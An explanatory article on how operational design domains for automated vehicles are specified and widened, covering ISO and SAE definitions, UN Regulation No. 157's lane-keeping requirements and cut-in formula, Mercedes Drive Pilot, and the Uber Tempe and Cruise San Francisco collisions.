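# Specifying and widening the conditions in which autonomous systems pursue the goals people intend

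## What an operational design domain states and what it leaves out

An operational design domain, or ODD, describes the conditions in which engineers have designed an automated vehicle to drive, such as the roads, weather, hours and traffic. A person with a driving licence may take a car almost anywhere, but an automated driving system (ADS) is more restricted. An ADS is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without constant human supervision. Its sensors and programs work well in some places and badly in others, so its maker has to state where it may operate. Makers of other autonomous machines face the same problem, and engineers have also applied the idea to the remote driving of trains. Buyers and regulators can use an ODD to identify the conditions in which to expect the intended behaviour. An ODD does not establish whether the system pursues what people want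 in those conditions, or whether it will continue to do so when the maker adds night driving or a new kind of road.

The standard definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from the engineering body SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function". These include limits of geography, environment and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road or traffic features. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

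J3016 also sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 has no automation, and at Levels 1 and 2 a human driver supervises throughout. A Level 3 system does all the driving inside its ODD, but a person must stay ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Levels 1 to 4 all have an ODD. Level 5 has none, but the system is only expected to handle roads and weather that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage, so a white-out or a flooded road would still stop the car.

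Regulators are now writing the ODD into law. In June 2026 a UN vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the drafts requires manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley. On 28 July 2026 the UN Secretary-General received a draft regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, which must go through a six-month period before it counts as adopted (United Nations, 2026).

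### A small ODD written out

Engineers specify the contents of an ODD using International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), which divides the conditions into three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions, signs and lane markings. A drawbridge counts as scenery because it stays in place even though it opens and closes. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the things that move, including the automated vehicle itself.

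Here is a complete ODD, invented for illustration, for a Level 4 feature that drives on motorways.

| Group | Attribute | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Motorway |
| Scenery | Lane markings | Clear |
| Scenery | Roadworks | None |
| Environmental conditions | Light | Daylight |
| Environmental conditions | Rain | None, or light (below 2.5 mm per hour) |
| Dynamic elements | Pedestrians and cyclists on the carriageway | None |
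| Dynamic elements | Own speed | Up to 100 km/h when dry, up to 80 km/h in light rain |

Suppose the car is travelling at 95 km/h on a dry afternoon, on a motorway with freshly painted lane markings, no roadworks, and no pedestrians or cyclists in sight. These conditions satisfy every row, so the car is inside its ODD.

An hour later, a storm brings 6 mm of rain per hour. SAE International states that a feature operates as designed only when all the variables meet their criteria, so the rain alone puts the car outside its operational design domain, even if the car could still satisfy the other rows by slowing down.

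If the rain stops but worn paint makes the lane lines disappear for two hundred metres, the car is outside its ODD on a literal reading of the table. But in a very similar example in J3016, a Level 3 feature that requires visible lane lines crosses a short gap by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead, and prompts the person to take over only when a longer gap comes. SAE International says brief changes of this kind are not necessarily an exit from the ODD, and leaves the decision to the ADS. Two competent engineers could therefore disagree about whether the car in the table has left its ODD. A manufacturer can remove the doubt by writing time into the boundary, as in ISO's example of an ODD that permits up to two minutes of heavy rain. The second row of the table could read "clear, with gaps of up to five seconds".

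### The ODD as a set of conditions

Disagreements like this have led researchers to restate the idea in mathematics. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE International never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", and starts one step further back, with the set of all conditions a vehicle could meet. Let each attribute have a set of possible values, D₁ for road type, D₂ for the presence of pedestrians, and so on. The operational domain is then every combination of values:

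OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

An ODD specification is a list of statements about the attributes, joined by "and". The ODD is the part of the operational domain in which the specification comes out true:

ODD = { c ∈ OD : Spec(c) is true }

Shakeri's example has three statements: the road is a motorway, no pedestrians are present, and the speed is at most 60 km/h. Three road types and a yes-or-no value for pedestrians give six combinations, and the first two statements allow only one of them. Checking whether a car is inside its ODD then means measuring the current conditions and evaluating the specification. The written description allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but the formula allows only speeds below 60, so they disagree about a car travelling at exactly 60.

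The full set of combinations grows quickly because each attribute multiplies its size. ISO's list has eight types of drivable area, each with or without active traffic management, which gives 16 combinations. Four states of lane marking (clear, blurred, absent, temporary) bring that to 64. Straight or curved road makes 128, and uphill, downhill or level makes 384. Seven types of lane make 2,688, and driving on the left or right makes 5,376, without counting weather or traffic. Ten further attributes with three values each would multiply that by 59,049, to about 317 million. Some combinations never occur, such as a motorway with a cycle lane, but removing them hardly slows the growth.

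Widening an ODD multiplies the combinations it contains in the same way. An ODD that allows one value on each of ten attributes contains a single combination. Allowing a second value on each raises that to 1,024, although the written description is only twice as long. Each combination also covers many situations, because any number of different events can happen on the same road in the same weather. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers leave out the increasingly improbable situations beyond the point where they judge the remaining risk low enough. That judgement may be sound, but as a result, evidence of safety "within the ODD" usually covers only a sample of the situations the ODD allows.

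A written specification also has gaps. For example, the table has no row for smoke, which could drift across the motorway from a field fire. Under the convention that Shakeri calls permissive, an attribute missing from the specification may take any value, so the car would still be inside its ODD. Skoglund and colleagues adopt the restrictive convention, which includes only what is listed, so the car would be outside. Under ISO's rule for geographic zones, when a maker names a zone as part of the ODD, everything in it is included unless the maker expressly excludes it. A maker that names a city therefore also includes conditions there that it did not foresee.

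Some of this work aims at a common file format. Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, interviewed 13 people at suppliers, carmakers, a research company and the Swedish transport authority. All of them accepted SAE International's definition and said that no standard format existed. They also disagreed on the order of work. One interviewee started with the product's purpose and derived the ODD from it, while another started with a rough ODD and adjusted it and the uses back and forth until they fitted. In April 2025 the standards association ASAM (2025) released OpenODD, a common data model that software can read and exchange. The format by Skoglund and colleagues uses a configuration language from Apple to reject lane widths outside the permitted range and require the engineer to choose left-hand or right-hand traffic. Such checks can catch a wrong value but not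 a condition that nobody thought to include, and Hawkins, in *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, notes that none of the published lists of attributes is presented as complete.

### Where the vehicle goes, and what happens at the edge

ISO calls the conditions where a company deploys a vehicle the target operational domain, whether or not the ODD includes them. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines it as the real-world conditions a system may experience during its deployment. For the invented motorway feature, it might be one motorway between two cities, all year round, including fog, night-time roadworks and the occasional stray dog. In one passage, ISO expects the target domain often to be larger than the ODD, but in another it treats the target domain as a requirement that the ODD of any ADS working there should cover. A city council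 buying a service would want an ODD that covers the whole target domain but should plan for one that doesn't, because ISO also concedes that in practice no ODD definition will cover every occurrence there.

Vehicles will therefore reach the limits of their ODD. An ODD exit occurs when one of the ODD's conditions stops holding, subject to the allowance for brief lapses. ISO wants the system to predict the exit early enough to hand over to a person who is ready to drive, continue in a reduced mode, or head for a minimal risk condition. At Level 3 the system normally hands over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after requesting the handover. At Level 4 the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help.

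SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not specify where the vehicle should stop. Proposed UN guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, lists the lane, the shoulder, a place off the highway and the nearest parking spot as possible stopping places. A car stopped in a live motorway lane and a car in a parking bay can therefore both be in a minimal risk condition, although the danger to other people is clearly different.

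J3016 allows an ADS to operate temporarily outside its ODD while it is getting to a stop. This is necessary because a storm, for example, can hit before the car reaches the shoulder. The car then drives briefly in conditions it was not designed for. Most of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed wanted a second description alongside the ODD, covering the conditions in which performance has degraded but is still safe.

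### Four claims that need separate evidence

"The car is designed for motorways in daylight" can imply much more than it states. At least four claims are easily confused here: that somebody has stated the conditions, that the system is competent in them, that its goals match human goals in them, and that it can detect when they no longer hold.

An ODD establishes only what the stated operating conditions are. According to SAE International, its levels reflect what the manufacturer intended, no set of tests can conclusively verify them, and a Level 5 feature does not drop to Level 4 because it meets a road it cannot handle. An ODD's limits may have little to do with engineering, since a manufacturer may also consider revenue or its own exposure to risk when setting them.

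Showing competence requires evidence from testing and operation. Hawkins gives the example of cameras that work poorly in bright sunlight at a low angle. If the ODD omits lighting, the assurance work may never examine it, and the hazard would then first appear on the road. If a maker cannot show that the vehicle is safe in the stated conditions, Hawkins proposes restricting them further, so that the safety claim covers only conditions supported by the evidence.

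Whether a vehicle can detect a condition depends on its sensors. Shakeri points out that a vehicle may have no sensor for smoke, so it could break a clear rule against driving in smoke without detecting it. ISO 34503 explains why monitoring matters but explicitly leaves monitoring requirements out of scope, and Shakeri finds that measurement methods are largely unstandardised. Hawkins lists detection, safe driving inside the conditions, and reaching a safe state as separate items.

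Hawkins's list doesn't include goals, and the standards largely omit them too. ISO comes closest to including them when it distinguishes an ODD from a scenario. The ODD states the operating conditions, while a scenario is a test case built from one part of those conditions and may also specify the vehicle's desired behaviour.

In the invented motorway example, on the same dry afternoon, a car has broken down on the hard shoulder and its driver is standing beside it. Two automated cars approach with the same ODD, the same sensors and equal driving ability. One slows and moves over a lane, losing four seconds. The other passes close by at 95 km/h. Neither hits anything, and both meet every condition in the table because the stranded driver is not on the carriageway, so the ODD does not rank one manoeuvre above the other.

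Three terms help describe the difference. The true objective is what the people concerned want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here those people include the passengers and the driver on the shoulder. A proxy is a measurable criterion that stands in for the true objective, such as a reward, a loss, a rule or a test. Goal match is agreement between the system's ranking of the available outcomes in a given situation and the ranking of the people concerned.

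Suppose the proxy penalty is one point for each second of delay and 1,000 points for a collision, and the close pass adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision. The expected penalty is 0.1 points for passing close and 4 points for the delay of moving over, so the system passes close. If the collision penalty is 100,000 points instead, the expected penalty for passing close rises to 10 points, so the system moves over. The ODD is the same in both cases. The two versions would drive identically on an empty road, so testing there would not reveal the difference.

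This is also why goal match has to be distinguished from competence. A bystander's video would look the same whether the car passed close because its cameras missed the person or because the system detected the person and gave more weight to avoiding delay. Better perception would fix only the first problem, which is a competence failure.

An ODD can carry some priorities indirectly. A lower speed limit in rain reflects somebody's view of acceptable risk, and Hawkins cites one proposed list of ODD factors that includes traffic laws and social norms. Some designers have proposed writing value priorities into the ODD itself. In ordinary practice, though, designers express priorities in the reward, the planning rules or the tests, and these priorities carry over when the system's maker widens the ODD. Robotaxi companies that moved from city streets onto freeways in 2025 and 2026 had to show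 that their cars could handle the speed. They also applied their existing priorities in situations where a few seconds of delay, a sudden stop or a close pass has different consequences than on city streets.

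## Automated lane keeping on motorways under UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 covers the approval of automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), Level 3 systems that steer, accelerate and brake within a lane while the driver does something else. It took effect on 22 January 2021, and United Nations records list 57 parties to it. The regulation began with slow motorway queues, which are among the easiest situations to automate because all the nearby traffic moves the same way, nobody should be on foot, and a car that stays in its lane has little to decide except its speed.

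An early version of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022) allowed a driver to activate the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The top speed was 60 km/h. The car had to stay between its lane markings even in an emergency, and the paragraph on lane changes was an empty placeholder. Within these limits, each manufacturer declares its own ODD, which may be narrower.

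Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, before the regulation was in force, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020). Regulators extended the rules to trucks, buses and coaches in November 2021 and agreed to the higher speed and automated lane changes in June 2022, according to Future Transport-News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h*. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), has been in force since 4 January 2023. The road conditions did not change, so the amendment would alter only the row for the car's own speed in the table-style ODD of the previous section.

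### From the transition demand to a standstill

At an ODD exit, the regulation first requires the system to detect that a condition no longer holds. Exits can be planned, such as reaching the junction where the driver wants to leave the motorway, or unplanned, such as meeting roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load that has fallen off a truck. The system must also start a handover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. To treat the driver as available, it needs at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Without them it gives a warning, which can last 15 seconds at most before the handover begins.

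The handover starts with a transition demand, a visual signal with a sound or vibration. Any film on the car's built-in screen stops immediately. The signal must become more insistent within four seconds. To take over, the driver has to hold the steering wheel. For an ordinary response to the demand, the system must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road.

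If the driver does nothing, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the demand. The manoeuvre may begin immediately if the car or the system has a severe failure. The system switches on the hazard lights and brings the car to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The car then stays where it is, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine.

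The demand must come early enough for the car to stop before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h a car covers 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s². A system that holds its speed during the handover must therefore issue the demand at least 524 m before the exit. At 60 km/h the distance is about 201 m.

Unplanned events leave less time for warning. Suppose the car detects from 150 m away that the lane markings end. At 130 km/h it reaches the unmarked stretch in about four seconds, when the driver may still be putting down a book. The regulation requires the system to keep driving throughout the handover. It may slow down but should not normally stop. A manufacturer that tested only inside the declared ODD would have no evidence of how well the car drives on the unmarked stretch.

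### Safe driving as a set of numbers

The regulation requires the car to cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An approval authority cannot measure compliance with this general requirement directly, so the regulation adds narrower ones. At 60 km/h, for example, the car must normally keep at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, behind the vehicle in front. It must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle and must avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can.

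A cut-in, where another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead, is harder to specify because some cut-ins leave no room for any car to stop. The regulation draws the line using time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. The automated car must avoid the collision if

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed between the two vehicles. The measurement takes place when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. Two further conditions apply: the other vehicle keeps a constant, lower speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

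The formula corresponds to a car that holds its speed for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at a constant 6 m/s². The car closes the gap by v_rel × 0.35 metres before braking and by v_rel² / 12 metres while braking. Dividing the total by v_rel gives the threshold. At the threshold, the two cars reach the same speed just as the gap reaches zero.

For situations without a specific rule of this kind, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". An annex includes two simulated drivers as guidance.

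The reactive driver responds to another car by braking, never by swerving. It treats up to 0.375 m of sideways drift by the other car as normal wandering. Once the car drifts further, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then increases deceleration to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) over 0.6 seconds.

The anticipating driver begins braking gently while there is still room. It first checks whether the other car's path and speed would lead to a collision. It also calculates a safe gap from its own reaction and stopping distances and the other car's stopping distance. This calculation resembles the safe-distance formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's mathematical specification of good driving. The anticipating driver's reaction time is also 0.75 seconds. It starts with comfortable braking of up to 4 m/s² and goes up to 6 m/s² if the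 gap becomes critical.

### One cut-in, worked through

An automated car is travelling at 60 km/h. A second car, 19 m ahead in the next lane and travelling at 30 km/h, starts to move across at 1 m/s. The lanes are 3.5 m wide and the second car is 1.8 m wide, so the second car has to move 1.15 m from the middle of its lane to reach the measuring point.

The speed difference is 8.33 m/s, which puts the threshold at 8.33 / 12 + 0.35 = 1.04 seconds. The other car takes 1.15 seconds to reach the measuring point. If the automated car has not braked by then, the gap is 9.4 m and the time to collision is 1.13 seconds. That is above the threshold, so the automated car must avoid the collision.

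The reactive driver would collide with the other car at a speed difference of about 11 km/h. When the drift exceeds 0.375 m, the gap is 15.9 m, but this driver needs 16.5 m to match the other car's speed.

The anticipating driver would avoid the collision. At these speeds, this driver begins to brake gently when the gap is below about 46 m. That is 12.5 m of reaction distance plus 34.7 m of comfortable stopping distance, minus the 5 m in which the other car could stop, plus a 2 m margin, which *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes is counted twice. A gap of 19 m is far below that threshold, so the driver reacts to the first sideways movement and ends up with more than 2.5 m to spare.

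Now suppose the other car starts its move 18 m ahead instead of 19. The time to collision at the measuring point falls to 1.01 seconds, so the formula no longer requires the automated car to avoid a crash. Whether the crash was preventable then depends on the guidance on the careful driver. Its two models give different results, with a crash for the reactive driver and none for the anticipating driver. An authority could reasonably call the same crash preventable or unpreventable.

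Researchers applying the regulation have had similar difficulties. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which provides test scenarios drawn from recorded German motorway traffic, notes that the regulation is open to interpretation. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examined the ways testers describe cut-ins and other scenarios in numbers, and found that the effect of choosing one over another also depends on the driver model and the pass criteria.

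### Collisions that the modelled driver could not avoid

If the other car starts its move only 12 m ahead, both modelled drivers crash, and the collision counts as unpreventable. Having such a category is reasonable because no vehicle can avoid every collision, and a manufacturer needs to know what it has to demonstrate. A system that braked at every small movement in the next lane would also be unpleasant to ride in and would make rear-end crashes more likely. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) warns that an overly careful reference driver could make automated cars too conservative to be useful.

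But the models also include a human limitation that nobody values for its own sake. A person needs most of a second to start braking, while a computer may need less. In this example, a car that began braking 0.2 seconds after the first sideways movement, at a full 8 m/s², would need only about 6 m to match speeds, so it could avoid the crash from 12 m away. The people in both cars would want it to do so, even if a human driver could not have.

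The regulation partly allows for this. According to its annex, an automated system is expected to be able to prevent some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards, and the general duty still requires the car to avoid any collision it safely can. When a crash is unavoidable, the system must keep trying to reduce the danger and may not simply switch itself off. But the regulation doesn't quantify any of these duties. A manufacturer that tuned its system only to match the modelled drivers would have little measurable reason to do better, or to prefer a crash at 10 km/h to one at 30 km/h.

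The regulation's criteria for excusing a collision are also used outside approval testing. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* uses the anticipating driver model to assign responsibility for simulated collisions, so fault depends on what the modelled driver could have done. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) turns the cut-in formula into a general safety measure and classes a vehicle as unsafe when its time to collision is below the threshold. In the regulation, a time to collision below that threshold instead relieves the automated car of the specific duty to avoid the crash.

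All of these measures concern collisions or the risk of them, which leaves out much of what passengers and other drivers care about. In the 19 m example, a considerate driver might have noticed the slow car's indicator and dropped back before it started to change lanes. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that scenario testing in general concentrates on avoiding collisions and lacks a way to evaluate good driving as a whole. The amended regulation requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users, but again gives no threshold for it.

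### Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, in 2021, according to EVMagz. The system let drivers take their eyes off the road, but the regulation originally limited it to 60 km/h, as Basic Tutorials reported when the UN agreed to raise the limit. That confined it mostly to traffic jams. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes also launched it in the United States in late 2023.

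The amendment lets manufacturers seek approval for speeds up to 130 km/h, but they still have to build a system that meets the requirements at those speeds. Mercedes later raised Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h, while the US version stayed at 60 km/h pending further approval, the company told Carscoops.

Mercedes has now largely withdrawn the system from sale. The S-Class facelift of January 2026 no longer offers it, and S&P Global (2026) expected the EQS facelift to drop it the same year. BMW is discontinuing its own Level 3 system in the 7 Series. S&P Global describes a product that cost €6,000 to €7,000, had limited uses and regularly deactivated. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites rising costs and changes among suppliers. These commercial reasons are not evidence that Drive Pilot drove badly within its ODD, but they show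 that a system whose ODD is narrow enough to specify well may be too limited to sell.

Mercedes engineers are still working on a Level 3 system, for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), company representatives told WardsAuto. Meanwhile, the company is offering a lower level of automation for a wider range of driving. It plans to introduce hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h in Germany at the end of 2026, followed by assistance in dense city traffic in 2027, according to Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*. Mercedes classes the city system as Level 2, DeMattia notes in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. The driver must always be ready to take over, and can supply judgement in situations that the designers did not specify.

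### What the higher speed changed

Raising the limit from 60 to 130 km/h took far more than replacing one number.

| Requirement | Original version, up to 60 km/h | Amended version, up to 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Forward sensor range | At least 46 m | At least 150 m for a top speed of 130 km/h |
| Following distance | Fixed time gaps | Fixed gaps up to 60 km/h, national rules above |
| Pedestrian walking across | Avoid a collision | Avoid up to 60 km/h, reduce the potential for a collision above |
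| Stop after an unanswered demand | In the car's own lane | In the safest place achievable |
| Lane changes | None | Optional in general, but a system faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach a safe stop |
| Cut-in formula | TTC > v_rel / 12 + 0.35 s | Unchanged |

The longer sensor range is needed because a car braking from 130 km/h at 5 m/s² takes about 130 m to stop. The remaining 20 m of the required range gives the system just over half a second to react before it has to brake harder than that.

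The cut-in formula could stay the same because it depends only on the difference in speed. Cars at 130 and 100 km/h need the same minimum gap, 8.7 m at the measuring point, as cars at 60 and 30 km/h. But the faster pair end up almost touching at 100 km/h, where any further mistake is much more dangerous than at 30 km/h, and the formula doesn't account for this difference.

The amendment weakened the pedestrian rule. Both versions require the car to avoid a clearly visible person who walks into its path at up to 5 km/h, near the middle of the car's front, but the amended version requires this only when the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h. Pedestrians may not use these roads, although a driver whose car has broken down might cross one. A person can step out well within the stopping distance of a car doing 130 km/h, so the original requirement could not simply be extended to that speed. Regulators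 could have kept the requirement and the lower speed limit. They accepted less protection for a rare pedestrian in return for faster travel, which is a choice between human goals as well as an engineering adjustment.

Lane changes required the most new text, because a car that changes lanes can force other people to brake. In May 2022 negotiators were still discussing unresolved questions about lane changes above 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The final rules set numerical limits on how much the automated car may disrupt other drivers. In an ordinary lane change, such as overtaking, it may not make an approaching driver brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap must never fall below the distance the automated car covers in one second. The limits are looser during a minimum risk manoeuvre, when the car is trying to reach a safe stop. It should then aim not to make the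 approaching driver brake harder than 3.7 m/s², and the gap may shrink to the distance it covers in half a second if it is moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder.

The system must also allow for drivers it cannot detect. If the lane behind appears empty, it must assume that a car is approaching at the limit of its rear sensors' range. For an ordinary lane change, the assumed speed is 30 km/h above the legal maximum or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. Some drivers exceed 160 km/h on stretches of German motorway without a speed limit.

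## Two collisions: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

An automated car on a city street has to predict what pedestrians and cyclists will do, and its predictions depend partly on assumptions engineers built into its software. A program may assume, for example, that a cyclist will follow the lane. Two collisions in the United States involved assumptions of this kind. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over.

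### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber's car was a Volvo fitted with an experimental ADS. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber tested it only on mapped routes on urban and rural roads, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, and not in heavy rain or snow. The car was inside its ODD on the evening of the crash. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

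An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian much earlier, from about 350 feet (107 m) away. She was walking across the road from left to right, pushing a bicycle.

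| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
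| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was to travel along that lane. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, which it classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary.

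Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. A few successive positions would have shown that the woman was moving steadily across the road, but the classification usually changed before the software had collected enough of them. When the classification did last, the software predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane, as a car or a cyclist would. It did not detect a conflict until 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was partly in the car's lane. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

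### The delay before braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, it held off braking for one second. During this "action suppression," the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert her. If the danger remained after that second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, provided this would prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.

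Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because of false alarms. A car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the people behind it, and other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents. Cruise later had a similar problem. Smart Cities Dive reported in 2024 that older software in Cruise's 1,194 US cars could brake unexpectedly when a cyclist or vehicle approached from behind.

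The effect of the delay can be estimated from the NTSB's figures. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 m/s. Immediate braking at a constant 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s, or 18 mph, instead of 39 mph. But removing the delay alone would have reduced it only to about 35 mph, because the system limited how fast the braking could build up. With no delay and the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, 20 m/s² per second, the impact speed would have been below 25 mph.

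The Volvo also had factory-installed emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the factory system on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

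### Perception errors and design assumptions in Tempe

The changing labels were perception errors. A person pushing a bicycle at night is hard to classify, and the NTSB expected an experimental system to make such mistakes.

The software's designers chose to discard the earlier positions, and they also chose how it treated pedestrians. It gave pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it could predict a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. In one passage the NTSB says that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. In another it says that the software could identify pedestrians but would not give them the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. In both accounts, the design did not provide for jaywalking.

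Uber did train its operators for jaywalkers, in scenarios with motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block. The nearest crosswalks to the crash site were 380 feet away in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other. The median had decorative brick that looked like a path, although signs prohibited crossing. The woman was breaking Arizona law by crossing there, and the NTSB thought drugs had possibly impaired her judgement, but a sober person might easily have done the same.

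Uber could have written "no pedestrians away from crosswalks" into the car's operational design domain (ODD). That would have made the document more accurate but not the car safer, because the car could have detected that it had left the ODD only by recognising the pedestrian.

### San Francisco, from the first impact to the final stop

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to write a legal review of its collision and the engineering consultancy Exponent to write a technical analysis. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator, with Exponent's partly redacted. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and GM. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two reports and was more critical of the car. He recommends assuming that both reports present the most favourable picture possible.

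At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off across the junction. A pedestrian then entered the crosswalk on the far side, against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking.

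The robotaxi was in the next lane, travelling at 17.6 mph. About two seconds later, the woman landed in its lane, when the robotaxi was 21.5 feet (6.6 m) from the point where it would hit her. It sent its first braking command half a second after that and struck her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after impact.

The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then moved off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. It came to a final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

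Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the robotaxi's first impact with the pedestrian, because people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. It calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane. But it also wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi had reacted earlier, when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with the braking calculation, because at that moment the robotaxi was more than 20 m from the point of impact and needed less than 7 m to stop.

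The software had the information to react earlier. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But it compared these paths only with the robotaxi's own, not with each other. It therefore relied on another assumption about other road users, that a conflict between two of them would not affect the robotaxi.

### Why the fallback caused injury

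The second movement was a fallback. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says that after a collision Cruise's system performed a manoeuvre to "minimize safety risks and other disruption". In many cases the vehicle pulled over, away from moving traffic, to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stop that ends an interrupted trip.

That is usually a sensible aim. If two cars scrape doors, leaving one in a traffic lane can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance. Cruise had another reason to keep lanes clear, because its cars had repeatedly blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews. Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have influenced the design.

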